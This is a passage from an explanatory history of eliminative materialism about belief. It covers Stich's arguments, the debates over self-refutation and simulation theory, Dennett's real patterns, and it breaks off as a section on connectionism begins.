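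Stich extended the argument to beliefs about places, times, other people and kinds of stuff. Someone frozen this afternoon and thawed in Iceland a century or two later, with every atom unchanged, would still believe that there were strawberry farms nearby, but the belief would now be false. Stich also used Hilary Putnam's thought experiment about a distant planet where the lakes contain a different liquid, XYZ, which the inhabitants also call "water". In 1700 a man on Earth hears that lizards dissolve in water and believes it. His double on the other planet hears the same words and believes them too. No lizard dissolves in H₂O, but some dissolve in XYZ, so only the double is right. One critic objected that the two men could not be physically identical, since human bodies contain water. Stich replied that the example could use a substance not found in bodies.

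The premise about truth is open to doubt. If Jones and Smith each believe that they will win the next presidential election, it is natural to say that they have the same belief, though at most one of them is right. Stich admitted in an appendix that ordinary judgement supports both calling these the same belief and calling them different beliefs. He based the premise instead on a common philosophical view that to believe something is to be related to an abstract object, such as a proposition, which represents the world as being a certain way. His argument counts against beliefs only if that view is correct.

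One could also try to divide belief as Stich had divided knowledge, into an inner belief that replicas share and its relations to the world. Stich granted that the replicas share some inner state. But that state accompanies a true belief in one and a false belief in the other, so it has no truth value of its own, and he thought a state without a truth value was not a belief. He could not prove that the division was impossible, and Fodor later attempted it.

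Stich barely defended the autonomy principle, reporting that he had yet to meet a psychologist who doubted it. Some philosophers did doubt it, including Tyler Burge and Patricia Kitcher. The principle is plausible for bodily movements, since the same inner states will move two replicas' arms in the same way. It is less plausible if psychologists also want to explain why one person's reaching got him a drink of water and his double's got him something else. Stich concluded only that many everyday explanations could not be turned into laws about belief. This did not show that there are no such laws, but it left the hope for a psychology of belief looking "idle and unmotivated".

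### Ascribing a belief as a comparison with oneself

Stich expanded the case into a book, *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science: The Case Against Belief* (1983). To judge whether scientists could use the concept of belief, he first gave an account of it in the chapter *A Content Theory of Belief*, building on Davidson's analysis of reported speech. In "Galileo said that the earth moves", Davidson took "that" to point to the speaker's own next words. Stich thought that belief reports work in a similar way. Someone who says "Andrea believes that lead floats on mercury" briefly acts the part of someone asserting that lead floats on mercury. The speaker claims that Andrea is in a state similar to the one that would normally underlie that assertion if the speaker made it sincerely.

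Similarity depends on what one is comparing. During the Cold War, someone discussing climate would have said that the USSR was more like Canada than Cuba, and someone discussing politics would have said the reverse. Stich named three main respects in which we compare beliefs:

- Causal-pattern similarity is a matter of how the two states interact with perception, other mental states and behaviour.
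- Ideological similarity is a matter of how far the beliefs surrounding the two states match.
- Reference similarity is a matter of whether the words the two people would use to express their beliefs refer to the same things.

Stich's example about reference concerns Tom, a modern American, and Dick, a Victorian Englishman. Each knows a few facts about a golf-playing politician called "Ike", and they would state them in the same words. But Tom has heard about Dwight Eisenhower, and Dick about Reginald Angell-James. Most people Stich asked said that the two men had different beliefs, even though the relevant states in their heads had the same potential causes and effects.

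Stich illustrated the importance of surrounding beliefs with the case of Mrs. T, who worked for his family when he was a child. She had followed politics closely in her youth, and the assassination of President William McKinley in 1901 had shocked her deeply. In her seventies she began to lose her memory. At first she forgot where she had left her knitting, and later she forgot what a president does and who George Washington was. In *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, Stich reports that some weeks before her death she could still answer at once that McKinley had been assassinated. But she did not know whether an assassinated person dies, and she could not remember what dying is or say whether she herself had died.

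Almost everyone Stich asked about the case said that Mrs. T no longer believed that McKinley was assassinated. For the sake of argument, he assumed that her reasoning was intact and that her beliefs were sentences stored in her brain, which the disease erased one by one. The sentence about McKinley survived with all its causal powers, because if someone had restored her other memories, it would have interacted with them as before. So if beliefs are identified by their potential causes and effects, this belief was unchanged. Stich concluded that, on our everyday concept, whether someone has a particular belief also depends on the beliefs surrounding it.

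Mrs. T's state gradually became less like ours, and there was no particular moment at which she stopped believing that McKinley was assassinated. Stich thought that the right description of her state also depends on why we are asking. He imagined an experiment in which Mrs. T sees her husband apparently receiving electric shocks. The experimenter tells her that a red button will stop them if McKinley was assassinated, and a green button will stop them if he was not. She rushes to the red button. It is hard to resist saying that she did so because she believed that McKinley was assassinated. Nothing in her head has changed, but we are now interested in how the state guides her actions, and in that respect it still resembles ours.

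The original story supports less than Stich wanted. Perhaps nobody can have beliefs about assassination without a few central beliefs about death, which Mrs. T had lost. That would explain why most people judge that she no longer believes McKinley was assassinated, without implying that this belief had already begun to change when she forgot who Washington was. The story of the buttons is better evidence that belief ascription depends on context, because the verdict changes even though Mrs. T does not.

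### Children, patients and animals

If ascribing a belief means comparing someone with oneself, the ascription depends on the observer as well as the person observed. It is also vague, because similarity comes in degrees, and it works worst for minds that differ most from the observer's.

Stich gave the example of children who can recite E = mc² but know almost no physics. He imagined two quiz show producers discussing a young contestant, Alice. One suggests Einstein's equation as the grand prize question, and the other objects that Alice knows that E = mc². The objection sounds right because the show tests only what Alice can say. If she had to use the equation to solve a problem, we would deny that she believed it.

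The beliefs of some psychiatric patients are harder still to describe. Stich mentioned a man who insisted, apparently sincerely, that he was both Jesus Christ and a heap of dung. If we take him at his word, we must suppose that he no longer notices obvious contradictions. But then his reasoning differs so much from ours that no English sentence seems to capture any of his beliefs, including the one he professed.

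When a dog called Fido chases a squirrel and then barks at the foot of an oak, we naturally say he believes that the squirrel is up the tree. That description begins to sound wrong once a sceptic points out that Fido would treat a squirrel-shaped machine the same way and has no idea that squirrels are animals. Stich (1979) concluded in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?* that the question was moot. By 1983 he thought that the same sentence about Fido could be true in one conversation and false in another.

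Stich argued that developmental, clinical and comparative psychologists, who study just these subjects, could not build a science on a vocabulary whose application depends on who is speaking and why. The vocabulary also lumps very different states together. Stich later wrote in *Replies to Critics* that common sense can attribute the same content to states in the heads of Einstein, a brain-damaged person and a dog.

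Context-sensitivity alone need not ruin a science. Stich himself observed that when an expert at a microscope calls a forgery "very similar" to a Rembrandt, the setting makes the standard clear and very strict. Psychologists could likewise agree on a standard for comparing beliefs. They would still be comparing everyone with healthy adults, which is a serious problem for a theory of toddlers or dementia but a much smaller one for a theory of how healthy adults make decisions.

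Stich may also have been wrong about the ordinary concept of belief. Hewson, a cognitive scientist at Edinburgh, tested his account experimentally and found that people favour a narrow notion of belief, which does not depend on the believer's surroundings. If this is right, belief conflicts much less with the autonomy principle. Stich later distrusted his own method of consulting intuitions about imaginary cases.

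### The syntactic theory of the mind

Stich proposed to replace the psychology of belief with what he called the syntactic theory of the mind. He built on Fodor's distinction, in *Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology* (1980), between two doctrines. According to the representational theory of mind, propositional attitudes are relations to mental representations. According to the computational theory, mental processes respond only to the form of these representations, as a computer responds only to the form of its symbols.

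Stich also used an example from Fodor, in which one program simulates the Six-Day War and another simulates a game of chess. By an unlikely coincidence, the two could be identical once translated into the computer's own code. The machine would then go through the same steps whether its symbols stood for tank divisions or for pawns. Stich inferred that if thinking is computation, psychologists can explain it by the form of the symbols and leave out what they stand for.

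A syntactic theorist begins by specifying a set of abstract formulas. The theorist then hypothesizes that each person's brain states can be matched to these formulas, so that causal relations among the states mirror formal relations among the formulas, and states the laws of psychology in terms of the formulas. One such law might be that someone with one stored state matched to "A" and another matched to "if A then B" will tend to acquire a third matched to "B". The law applies whatever "A" is about. Different kinds of brain state may be matched to the same formula in different people.

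Stich's theory keeps much of folk psychology's structure, including inner states with parts that can recur in other states. Some of these states work much as beliefs do, and others much as desires do. The theory drops truth, reference and everything else that makes a state about something. Stich kept the inner sentences that the Churchlands objected to, but removed their meaning. His theory also satisfies the autonomy principle, since replicas always match in syntax.

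In *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax*, first published in 1991, Stich (2011) clarified that two people's states count as the same only if they interact in much the same way with stimuli and behaviour, as well as with other inner states. He called this standard "fat" syntax. It assigns different states to many people whom we would ordinarily say share a belief. If a trusted friend had told Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, that there was a cat in the room, she would have come to believe it, as a sighted person would. But many sights and sounds that could have given the sighted person this belief could not have given it to Keller, so their states differ in fat syntax.

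Stich regarded such fine distinctions as an advantage, because the underlying processes differ. But a theorist who mentions only syntax may need several laws where a theorist who mentions belief needs one. For example, someone who is afraid of cats and believes there is one in the room will tend to leave, whether they saw it, heard it or read about it in braille. Egan (1989) argued that content-based theories readily explain a large class of behavioural regularities that seem to be beyond syntactic theories altogether.

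### The insomnia experiment and the two systems

Late in the book, Stich asked whether experiments might show that folk psychology is wrong about how the mind is organised. We assume that the same state leads someone to say "It's going to rain" and to take an umbrella. This assumption is part of a broader idea that beliefs are separate states which can act individually. Stich introduced that idea in the book, and it was later named propositional modularity.

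Stich's best-known evidence against the assumption came from an experiment that the psychologists Michael Storms and Richard Nisbett published in 1970. They asked people with insomnia to record when they went to bed and when they fell asleep. After two ordinary nights, the subjects took a placebo before bed on two more. Storms and Nisbett told one group that the pill would cause alertness and a racing heart, and told another that it would calm them. They expected the first group to blame the pill for their restlessness, worry less and fall asleep sooner. They expected the second to feel restless despite a supposedly calming pill, conclude that they must be very upset, and lie awake longer.

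The results matched the prediction. In Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's 1977 summary, the first group fell asleep 28% faster than before, the second took 42% longer, and a control group did not change. Yet the subjects did not mention any such reasoning about the pills when the experimenters asked them to explain the change. People who had slept better said, for example, that an exam was over or that trouble with a girlfriend was clearing up. Nisbett and Wilson collected many similar cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory*, they found that people mispredict their own behaviour in just the circumstances where they also make up explanations for it.

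Wilson then suggested that one mental system, mostly unconscious, controls behaviour, while another, verbal system tries to explain it. In an experiment he published with Jay Hull and Jim Johnson in 1981, students agreed to visit elderly people in a nursing home, some under more pressure than others. Those who had felt little pressure were later more willing to help another group, as if they had concluded that they were helpful people. Asking students to think about their reasons for the first decision affected how helpful they said they were, but not whether they volunteered again.

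Stich argued that if these systems store information separately, no single state does everything a belief should do, even when the systems agree. When they disagree, we cannot say which one contains the person's belief. He was strongly inclined to say that if information is stored this way, there are no beliefs.

Kellogg and Baron repeated the insomnia experiment in 1975 and found the opposite effect, and Bootzin, Herman and Nicassio also failed to reproduce the original result in 1976. The experiment was a poor test of Stich's idea in any case. The subjects' behaviour was supposed to diverge from what they said, but the only evidence of when they fell asleep was their own reports.

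Better evidence supports the general finding that people invent reasons for what they do. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph. Most did not notice the switch, and many explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected. Jenson (2015) revived the argument for elimination with newer studies in which people's statements and actions point to different beliefs. Jenson argues that when independent ways of detecting a theoretical entity disagree badly enough, the entity does not exist.

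But a person who misidentifies the cause of their behaviour may still have beliefs. In the insomnia experiment, the subjects were wrong about why their sleep had changed, but Storms and Nisbett's own explanation was that the subjects believed what they had heard about the pills. To conclude that nobody has beliefs, Stich needed evidence that speech and action draw on separate stores in general, including when someone says that it will rain and takes an umbrella, and none of these experiments provides it.

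### Unfit for science or unreal

Stich's arguments support a weaker conclusion, that scientists should not use the concept of belief, and a stronger one, that there are no beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the weaker kind of claim to one about weeds. Weeds exist, but botanists have no use for the category because it groups unrelated plants by what gardeners dislike. Dropping a category from science while granting that its members are real is called kind dissolution.

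The autonomy principle and the similarity account support only the weaker conclusion, and the similarity account even counts against the stronger one. If "Fido believes a squirrel is up the tree" means that Fido is in a state sufficiently like one of ours, such statements are often true, as Stich accepted. In the 1991 essay, Stich described his "official" thesis as the claim that serious psychology should not invoke belief and desire, and added that this does not entail that beliefs and desires do not exist. To argue that they do not exist, he had to rely on the evidence for two systems and on the assumption that if folk psychology is wrong enough about beliefs, there are none.

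Fodor rejected even the weaker conclusion. In *Psychosemantics* (1987), he conceded that scientists cannot classify beliefs exactly as common sense does, and he offered them a revised notion called narrow content. The narrow content of a thought is a function, in the mathematical sense, from the thinker's context to what would make the thought true. For the two men who believed the story about lizards, the function gives:

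- on Earth: the thought is true if lizards dissolve in H₂O;
- on the other planet: the thought is true if lizards dissolve in XYZ.

Both men have this function in their heads, but one has a false belief and the other a true one because they live in different places. Narrow content satisfies the autonomy principle because replicas always share it.

Narrow content is hard to state in words because the sentence "lizards dissolve in water" already has its ordinary Earth content. Stich thought this problem was easy to solve. He introduced a bracketed form, "believes that [lizards dissolve in water]", which applies to everyone who believes in the ordinary sense that lizards dissolve in water, and to all their replicas.

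Stich objected that narrow content is too coarse. Helen Keller and a sighted person who both believe that there is a cat in the room have the same ordinary content, and therefore the same narrow content, even though their states work very differently. If mental processes respond only to syntax, as Fodor agreed, many of the laws that describe them must refer to differences that narrow content does not capture. Stich added that narrow content inherits the vagueness and context-sensitivity of the ordinary content from which Fodor constructed it.

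Fodor had said that a psychological theory vindicates the propositional attitudes if its states can be true or false, have causal powers, and largely fit the generalisations of folk psychology. Stich accepted only that the states have causal powers, and counted the other two conditions against Fodor.

A science can have true laws that ignore differences in mechanism, so the objection about coarseness is not decisive. The gas laws hold for gases with different molecules, and the generalisation about people who are afraid of cats holds for blind and sighted people. The objection about context is harder for Fodor to answer, because he needed a stable way to say which states share a content, and he had taken his from common sense.

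Stich and Fodor both assumed that the mind is a computer working on sentence-like symbols. By the time of this exchange, researchers were building artificial neural networks that seemed to work without such symbols. Stich thought neither his theory nor Fodor's would fit these networks easily, and he used the networks in his next argument against belief.

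## 1984–1994: Self-refutation, simulation and patterns in behaviour

Many philosophers thought they could reject eliminativism without waiting for neuroscience, because anyone who asserts it seems to refute it in the act. C. D. Broad had dismissed Pure Materialism on similar grounds in 1925. Devitt (1990), in *Transcendentalism About Content*, set out the simplest version of the argument in order to reject it:

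1. An eliminativist sincerely denies that beliefs exist.
2. She must therefore believe what she is saying.
3. This means that at least one belief exists, namely hers.
4. Her position is therefore incoherent.

The last step goes too far, because the sentence "There are no beliefs" does not contradict itself. It was presumably true of the earth before any animals lived there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the complaint must instead be that eliminativists do something that disproves their thesis, like someone who says aloud "I am not speaking."

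Eliminativists also reject the second step, which relies on the folk-psychological principle that people believe what they sincerely assert. They think that something other than belief causes people's assertions, including eliminativists' own. Devitt added that a person can talk without accepting the folk theory of talking.

### The vitalist's reply

Churchland had addressed a version of the self-refutation argument that concerned meaning. In this version, a statement of eliminativism is meaningless unless it expresses a belief and an intention to communicate. If eliminativism is true, the speaker has neither, so the statement is meaningless and cannot be true. Churchland replied that the argument assumes that words get their meaning from the speaker's beliefs and intentions. One could avoid the absurd result just as well by giving up that theory of meaning as by giving up eliminativism.

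He illustrated this with a parody he credited to Patricia Churchland. In the seventeenth century, people commonly believed that living things differ from dead ones because they contain a vital spirit. Suppose someone denies this. A vitalist answers that if the denial is true, the speaker has no vital spirit and must be dead, so his words are meaningless. The vitalist has assumed that only vital spirit could keep the speaker alive, which is what the speaker denies.

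The parody is a good answer to critics who treat belief as the only possible explanation of something both sides accept, such as sincere assertion or meaningful speech. Devitt's four steps and the argument about meaning both treat belief this way. But the man who denied vital spirit did not deny that he was alive, which anyone could confirm by watching him breathe. Eliminativists who deny only beliefs resemble him. The parody does little for those who deny that anything has content, including their own sentences. They are closer to someone who says that nothing is alive, which is a much worse position to be in.

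### Cognitive suicide

The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker argued in "The Threat of Cognitive Suicide", a chapter of *Saving Belief* (1987), that the concepts of rational acceptance, assertion and error are all in doubt if nobody has beliefs. As we ordinarily understand it, to accept a theory rationally is to believe it for good reasons. Someone who asserts a sentence means something by it, unlike a parrot, and someone who makes an error takes the world to be different from how it is. Eliminativists seem to need all these concepts, since they offer evidence, assert a conclusion and say that everyone else is mistaken.

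The parody is a partial answer to Baker. A vitalist could have said that growth, healing and reproduction would make no sense without vital spirit, but biologists went on to explain all of them without it. Eliminativists had no comparable account of what it is to accept a theory for good reasons, and a parody cannot provide one. Devitt's assessment was about right. He thought that much of Baker's discussion worked as an argument that eliminativism is implausible, but objected to her moving from there to the charge that it is incoherent.

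Even firm opponents of eliminativism disliked the self-refutation argument. Lycan called arguments from cognitive suicide "hopeless" and offered one modelled on G. E. Moore's replies to sceptics and idealists. He argued that we are more certain of ordinary facts, such as that Granny wants a beer and believes there is one under the sofa, than of any philosophical premise in an argument against them, so we should reject one of the premises. Eliminativists can answer that people were once just as certain that the sun moves. Still, Lycan's argument shows where the burden of proof lies without relying on the claim that eliminativists contradict themselves.

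### Boghossian's argument about truth

Paul Boghossian's argument in *The Status of Content* (1990) is directed at people who deny content altogether. It does not assume that assertion requires belief, so the parody does not affect it. Boghossian first argued that they cannot deny content only to mental states, because the usual arguments against mental content count equally against the meanings of words. Wright (1993), in *Eliminative Materialism: Going Concern or Passing Fancy?*, agreed for the further reason that words have their meanings by convention, and conventions depend on what people believe and intend.

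If words have no meaning of this kind, no sentence has a truth condition, a way the world must be for the sentence to be true. The truth condition of "Snow is white" is that snow is white. Boghossian asked what eliminativists could say about the following sentence, which we can call T:

"Snow is white" has the truth condition that snow is white.

Suppose they say that T is false. A sentence is false only if the world is not as the sentence requires, so T must have a truth condition. According to a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* of Boghossian's collection of papers, *Content and Justification*, sentences attributing truth conditions then both have and lack truth conditions.

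Alternatively, eliminativists could say that T does not state a fact, much as A. J. Ayer held that calling an act wrong only expresses disapproval of it. Boghossian argued that this leads to a contradiction about truth:

- On a deflationary view of truth, to call a sentence true is just to assert it again. Any meaningful statement can be true in this thin sense, including T. So anyone who says that T is not the kind of sentence that can be true must mean something more by "true". They must treat truth as a real property, which philosophers call robust truth.
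- Whether a sentence is true depends partly on its truth condition. But on this proposal, having a truth condition is not a real property of a sentence. So being true is not a real property either.

Devitt answered that eliminativists want to replace the theory of meaning based on truth conditions, so they would not describe their position in terms of truth. Any replacement theory would have its own way of marking sentences as bad. If it judged sentences by evidence, for instance, eliminativists could say that T is disconfirmed.

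Devitt and Rey (1991), in *Transcending Transcendentalism*, added that eliminativists can call T false without contradicting themselves if they distinguish the two notions of truth. T attributes a robust truth condition to a sentence, so calling it false in the thin sense only repeats that no sentence has such a condition. According to Devitt and Rey, Boghossian conceded this but argued that the position still commits eliminativists to the contradiction about truth. Devitt and Rey replied that one can deny that sentences have a property of robust truth without supposing that the property exists, just as an atheist can say that nothing is divine without committing herself to divinity.

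Wright accepted both of Boghossian's steps but denied that they conflict. He argued that they contradict each other only if there is a fact about which statements are factual. Anyone who thinks there are no facts about content has to reject that assumption anyway, and can do so by distinguishing robustly true statements from merely correct ones and classing their own remarks about meaning as merely correct. Wright had in mind a milder eliminativist, who keeps using the language of belief but denies that it describes anything real.

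These replies show that one can deny content consistently, but they give little reason to do so. In Devitt's formulas, the new theory's terms of praise and blame are just the letters "G" and "B", short for "good" and "bad", and he thought no eliminativist had come close to saying what they stand for. And if the replacement for truth did everything that truth does, critics could say that truth had survived in a revised form, as light did.

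Boghossian's argument targets only some forms of eliminativism. The Churchlands replaced sentences in the head with positions in a space of neural activity, which can still represent cats, correctly or incorrectly. Eliminativists of this sort can keep truth conditions, or something like them, for sentences. The argument is a stronger objection to Stich's syntactic theory, at least if the theory is meant as a complete account of the mind.

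### Predicting people without a theory

Another group of critics attacked the premise that folk psychology is a theory. Robert Gordon and Jane Heal in 1986, and Alvin Goldman in 1989, proposed that we predict what other people will do by simulating them. To predict whether Jay will go to the party, you imagine wanting to avoid Sally and believing that she will be there. You feed these pretend states into your own decision-making system, which produces a decision to stay at home. Instead of acting on that decision, you predict that Jay will stay at home. You don't need laws about what people with such beliefs and desires tend to do, because your mind works the same way as Jay's.

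Heal stressed how little psychological knowledge simulation requires. If you want to know whether a friend will conclude that she can reach the shop before it closes, you think about buses and opening hours, not about psychology. A theory that predicted her conclusion would have to specify which of her beliefs are relevant to which others. Patricia Churchland had raised a similar problem for the view that beliefs are sentences in the head.

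Simulation theory seemed to defeat eliminativism, because if we do not use a theory to understand people, we cannot be using a false one. Stich and Shaun Nichols accepted this inference in *Folk Psychology: Simulation or Tacit Theory?* (1992), and enjoyed the irony that on this view it is folk psychology that does not exist. But they did not accept simulation theory, and looked for cases that could count against it.

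Their test uses cases where people try to predict behaviour that depends on a quirk of human psychology they don't know about. Someone who predicts by theory will get these cases wrong, because the theory doesn't include the quirk. Someone who simulates should get them right, because their own decision system has the same quirk, so the simulation will reproduce it.

One of their cases came from an experiment that the psychologist Ellen Langer published in 1975. Office workers bought $1 tickets for a football lottery with a $50 prize. The tickets were cards with pictures of players. Langer let half of the workers choose a card and gave the other half one. On the morning of the draw, the experimenter told each worker that someone else wanted a ticket and asked how much they would sell theirs for. Choosing a card does not improve its chance of winning, but the workers who had chosen theirs asked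 for $8.67 on average, while the others asked for $1.96.

People who hear about the set-up do not expect a gap like this. They should expect it if they make predictions by imagining themselves in the two situations and seeing what price they would set. Stich and Nichols also cited shoppers who were offered four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right, which people do not predict either.

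Simulation theorists answered that the predictors had started from the wrong inputs, because reading two sentences about a lottery is not much like picking out a card and keeping it for days. Nichols, Stich and two colleagues tried to meet this objection in 1996 by showing people a film of someone choosing or receiving a ticket, and the viewers still failed to predict the difference. But in 1995 Anton Kühberger and colleagues had trouble reproducing Langer's effect, and if people do not reliably behave this way, those who don't predict it are not making a mistake. Heal defended simulation differently, by claiming only that we simulate one another's reasoning, and nobody reasons that a card is worth four times as much because they picked it.

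Studies of children did not settle the matter. Three-year-olds tend to expect other people to act on what the child knows, even when those people don't know it. Gordon took this as a sign that young children simulate but have not yet learned to adjust for differences between themselves and others. Theory-theorists such as Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman thought children pass through stages much like those of someone acquiring a theory. The evidence as a whole fits a mixture of theory and simulation, which Nichols and Stich themselves came to defend in 2003.

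### What "folk psychology" refers to

Stich soon decided that he had been wrong about what follows if simulation theory is true. Ian Ravenscroft persuaded him with an argument that the two published together in *What is folk psychology?* (Stich and Ravenscroft 1994). They pointed out that philosophers had been using "folk psychology" for at least two different things.

Stich and Ravenscroft distinguished an external and an internal sense of "folk psychology". In the external sense, it is a set of statements that nearly everyone accepts, which David Lewis called platitudes. An example is that someone sitting at a bar who wants to order a beer, and has no stronger conflicting desire, will typically order one. In the internal sense, it is whatever mechanism in our heads enables us to describe, explain and predict what people do.

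They compared the distinction to one in linguistics. Some linguists ask only that a grammar imply the right judgements about which sentences are grammatical. Others, following Noam Chomsky, want it to describe the rules in speakers' heads that they use to make those judgements. Several quite different grammars could meet the first requirement, including ones that don't describe those rules.

The mechanism is unlikely to simply store the platitudes. There are far too many to store, since anyone who accepts the one about beer will accept endless others like it. Nor would they be enough to predict people, which probably also requires a good deal of information that nobody can put into words.

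To explain how such a mechanism could be built, Stich and Ravenscroft borrowed a story that Fodor told in 1968 about tying shoes. A little man in the head fetches a book called *Tying One's Shoes* and follows its instructions, pressing a button for each. Less capable little men do the work behind each button, and their tasks get simpler at every level until the nervous system can perform them directly. Stich and Ravenscroft added that the man might have two books, one containing statements, such as the laws of physics, and the other containing instructions for using those statements to solve problems. Only the statements can be true or false. If folk psychology in the internal sense consists only of instructions, it can work well or badly, but an eliminativist cannot show that it is false.

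The same goes for some neural networks and for what psychologists call mental models. A network may store information in a form that translates into one definite set of statements, or it may not. The options are as follows:

| What "folk psychology" refers to | Can it be false? |
|---|---|
| The platitudes that people accept | Yes |
| A theory that organises the platitudes | Yes, but there may be several equally good ones |
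| An inner store of general statements, with rules for using them | Yes, the statements can |
| An inner network or model that translates into one set of statements | Yes |
| An inner system of rules alone | No |
| An inner network or model with no such translation | No |

If simulation theory is correct, there is no inner theory of the mind, and eliminativists have no target in the internal sense. But simulation theorists do not deny that people accept the platitudes, and the platitudes could still be false. So simulation theory would force eliminativists to state their view in external terms without refuting it. The external version faces two possible problems. There may be no single theory that organises the platitudes for eliminativists to attack. The platitudes may also have little to do with how people predict one another, in which case showing that they are false would be less significant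 than it sounds.

One option in Stich and Ravenscroft's table, which treats folk psychology as a set of instructions, protects belief from elimination less than it seems to, because instructions often presuppose facts. The instruction "find out what the person wants" would be useless, or at least misguided, if nobody wanted anything. Stich and Ravenscroft mentioned this in a footnote and left open how to make the idea of presupposition precise.

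Ramsey thought eliminativism needed only the weaker assumption that we have a concept of belief which nothing satisfies. The external reading fits this assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of cherubs, which are presumably not part of any explanatory theory, but that is no reason to think they might exist.

Simulation theory does give some support of another kind to those who think beliefs and desires exist. In the usual version, the decision system takes beliefs and desires as inputs, or pretend ones when it is simulating. If psychologists confirmed that description, they would have found that beliefs and desires exist and affect our decisions. An eliminativist would have to reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia suggests, that the system runs on other states that we mistake for beliefs and desires. That is possible, but the eliminativist's case would then depend on what those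 states are like, and we can learn very little about that from the dispute over simulation.

### Dennett's noisy image

We often predict people's behaviour successfully, whether by theory or by simulation. Dennett thought this success was closely connected with what beliefs are. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he defended a "mild realism", on which beliefs are patterns in behaviour that we can pick out only by treating someone as a rational agent.

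Dennett explained what makes a pattern real with six small images. The same program printed each one as ten rows of ninety dots, alternating ten black dots with ten white ones. Without interference, this gives five black squares separated by white ones, a pattern he named "bar code". He let random noise change some of the dots, at rates between 1% and 50%. At 1% the squares are obvious, at 25% they are ragged but visible, and at 50% nobody can tell the image from random dots.

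One can always describe such an image by listing the colour of every dot, which takes 900 bits. If the image has a pattern, one can instead state the rule for the squares and list the exceptions. Dennett proposed that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

Claude Shannon's theory of information shows how much shorter the description can be. If noise changes each dot with probability p, then recording the exceptions takes on average

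H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per dot. At 1% noise this is about 0.08 bits per dot, or 73 bits for the image, plus a few more for the rule. At 10% it is about 422 bits and at 25% about 730. At 50% it is 900, so the rule saves nothing. The pattern can therefore be real even when a quarter of the dots are wrong, and it fades out by degrees.

In the case of belief, the dots correspond to the details of what someone does, and the rule to a description of what they believe and want. The description of Jay as wanting to avoid Sally leaves out nearly everything about his movements and gets some things wrong. We can still use it to predict where he won't be this evening, with a tiny fraction of the work of tracking his neurons. Dennett had argued earlier that even Martians who could predict the motion of every particle in a stockbroker's body would miss something if they did not see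 that he was placing an order. They would not know that he could have placed the same order with quite different movements.

Two people may find different patterns in the same image, one using a simple rule with many exceptions and the other a more complicated rule with fewer. Dennett accepted that two interpreters could likewise ascribe different beliefs to the same person and predict that person's behaviour equally well, without there being any further fact about which interpreter was right.

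Eliminativists can agree that there is a pattern in behaviour and still deny that it consists of beliefs. Ptolemy's astronomers placed each planet on a small circle, an epicycle, whose centre moved around a larger one. This compressed a huge number of observations into a few circles and captured a real pattern in the planets' positions, even though epicycles did not exist. Churchland's sketch of brain states as shapes, with sentences as their shadows, shows how the same thing could happen in psychology. The philosopher Alex Rosenberg later took a similar line. He holds that our theory of other minds spread because it helped our ancestors to trust one another and cooperate, but is completely false, as van Woudenberg (2020) recounts in *Self-Defeat, Inconsistency, and the Debunking of Science*.

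The comparison with epicycles is fair if "belief" refers to something inside people that produces the pattern, but it fails if "belief" refers to the pattern itself, because nobody disputes that the pattern is there. Dennett's example shows that belief talk, unlike talk of demons, has something real to describe, but it does not decide between these readings.

### How much belief talk commits us to

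Several philosophers argued that the ordinary concept of belief requires very little. Terence Horgan and George Graham called their version "southern fundamentalism", after the part of the United States where they taught. They held that folk psychology is a theory, but an austere one. They argued that if neuroscientists found nothing like a sentence anywhere in the brain, most people would conclude that wanting does not require sentences in the brain, rather than that no one had ever wanted anything. If competent speakers would react that way, the requirement was never part of the concept. Dennett put it more bluntly, saying it was curious to try to refute folk psychology by refuting Jerry Fodor.

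Jackson and Pettit reached a similar position from functionalism. If a belief is whatever state plays a certain role, then neuroscientists who find out which state plays that role have found out what the belief is, however strange that state looks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, such views make eliminativism possible but unlikely.

Bogdan, in *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology*, found little evidence that common sense has any view about how the mind is built. When he introspected on his spontaneous thinking, he found loose, unfocused associations rather than an orderly sequence of sentences. The ordinary idea of a thinker does not help either, because we count a person or an animal as a thinker if it seems to deliberate and solve problems, without asking how it does so. Bogdan granted that beliefs must depend on some inner machinery, but that commitment is so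 weak that hardly any discovery could upset it. He thought that anyone who read a stronger commitment into common sense was misrepresenting it.

Accounts that require only the right pattern of behaviour for belief can be too permissive. In 1981 Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table that its programmers filled in beforehand. Its behaviour fits the pattern perfectly, but most people who hear how it works deny that it understands anything. So on the ordinary concept, having beliefs depends partly on what goes on inside, not only on behaviour. The example gives no reason to doubt that people have beliefs, since nobody thinks that our brains contain such a table.

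Everyday explanations may also limit what can count as a belief. Jay, for example, believes that Sally will be at the party and that he has to get up early, and each belief gives him a reason to stay at home. We ordinarily think he could hold both beliefs but stay at home because of only one. If that is part of what we mean by belief, then one belief must be able to cause an action while another plays no part in it, and whether brains work that way is a scientific question. In 1990 Stich, with William Ramsey and Joseph Garon, argued that in one kind of neural network the question of which belief played a causal role has no answer.

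## 1988–1995: Neural networks and the claim that beliefs are separate states

By the late 1980s, researchers were building artificial neural networks that could store many facts without giving each one its own location. The attempt to model the mind with such networks is called connectionism. Stich first based an argument on connectionism in 1988, in *From connectionism to eliminativism*, a short commentary on a paper by the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky. He directed the argument at psychologists who explain thought by operations on inner symbols, as he had done himself in his syntactic theory.

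Suppose someone believes that a hippie touched a debutante, then comes to believe that he did not. On a symbolic theory, the person's brain adds a "not" to a stored sentence. To change a network's answer from yes to no, a researcher retrains it, which alters connections throughout. Usually no identifiable group of elements represents the touching both before and after retraining. Stich concluded that if networks proved to be the better models, mental symbols did not exist. He left folk psychology for later, and took it up with William Ramsey and Joseph Garon. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990), they argued that if networks of a certain kind accurately model human memory, there are no beliefs either.

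### Units, weights and training

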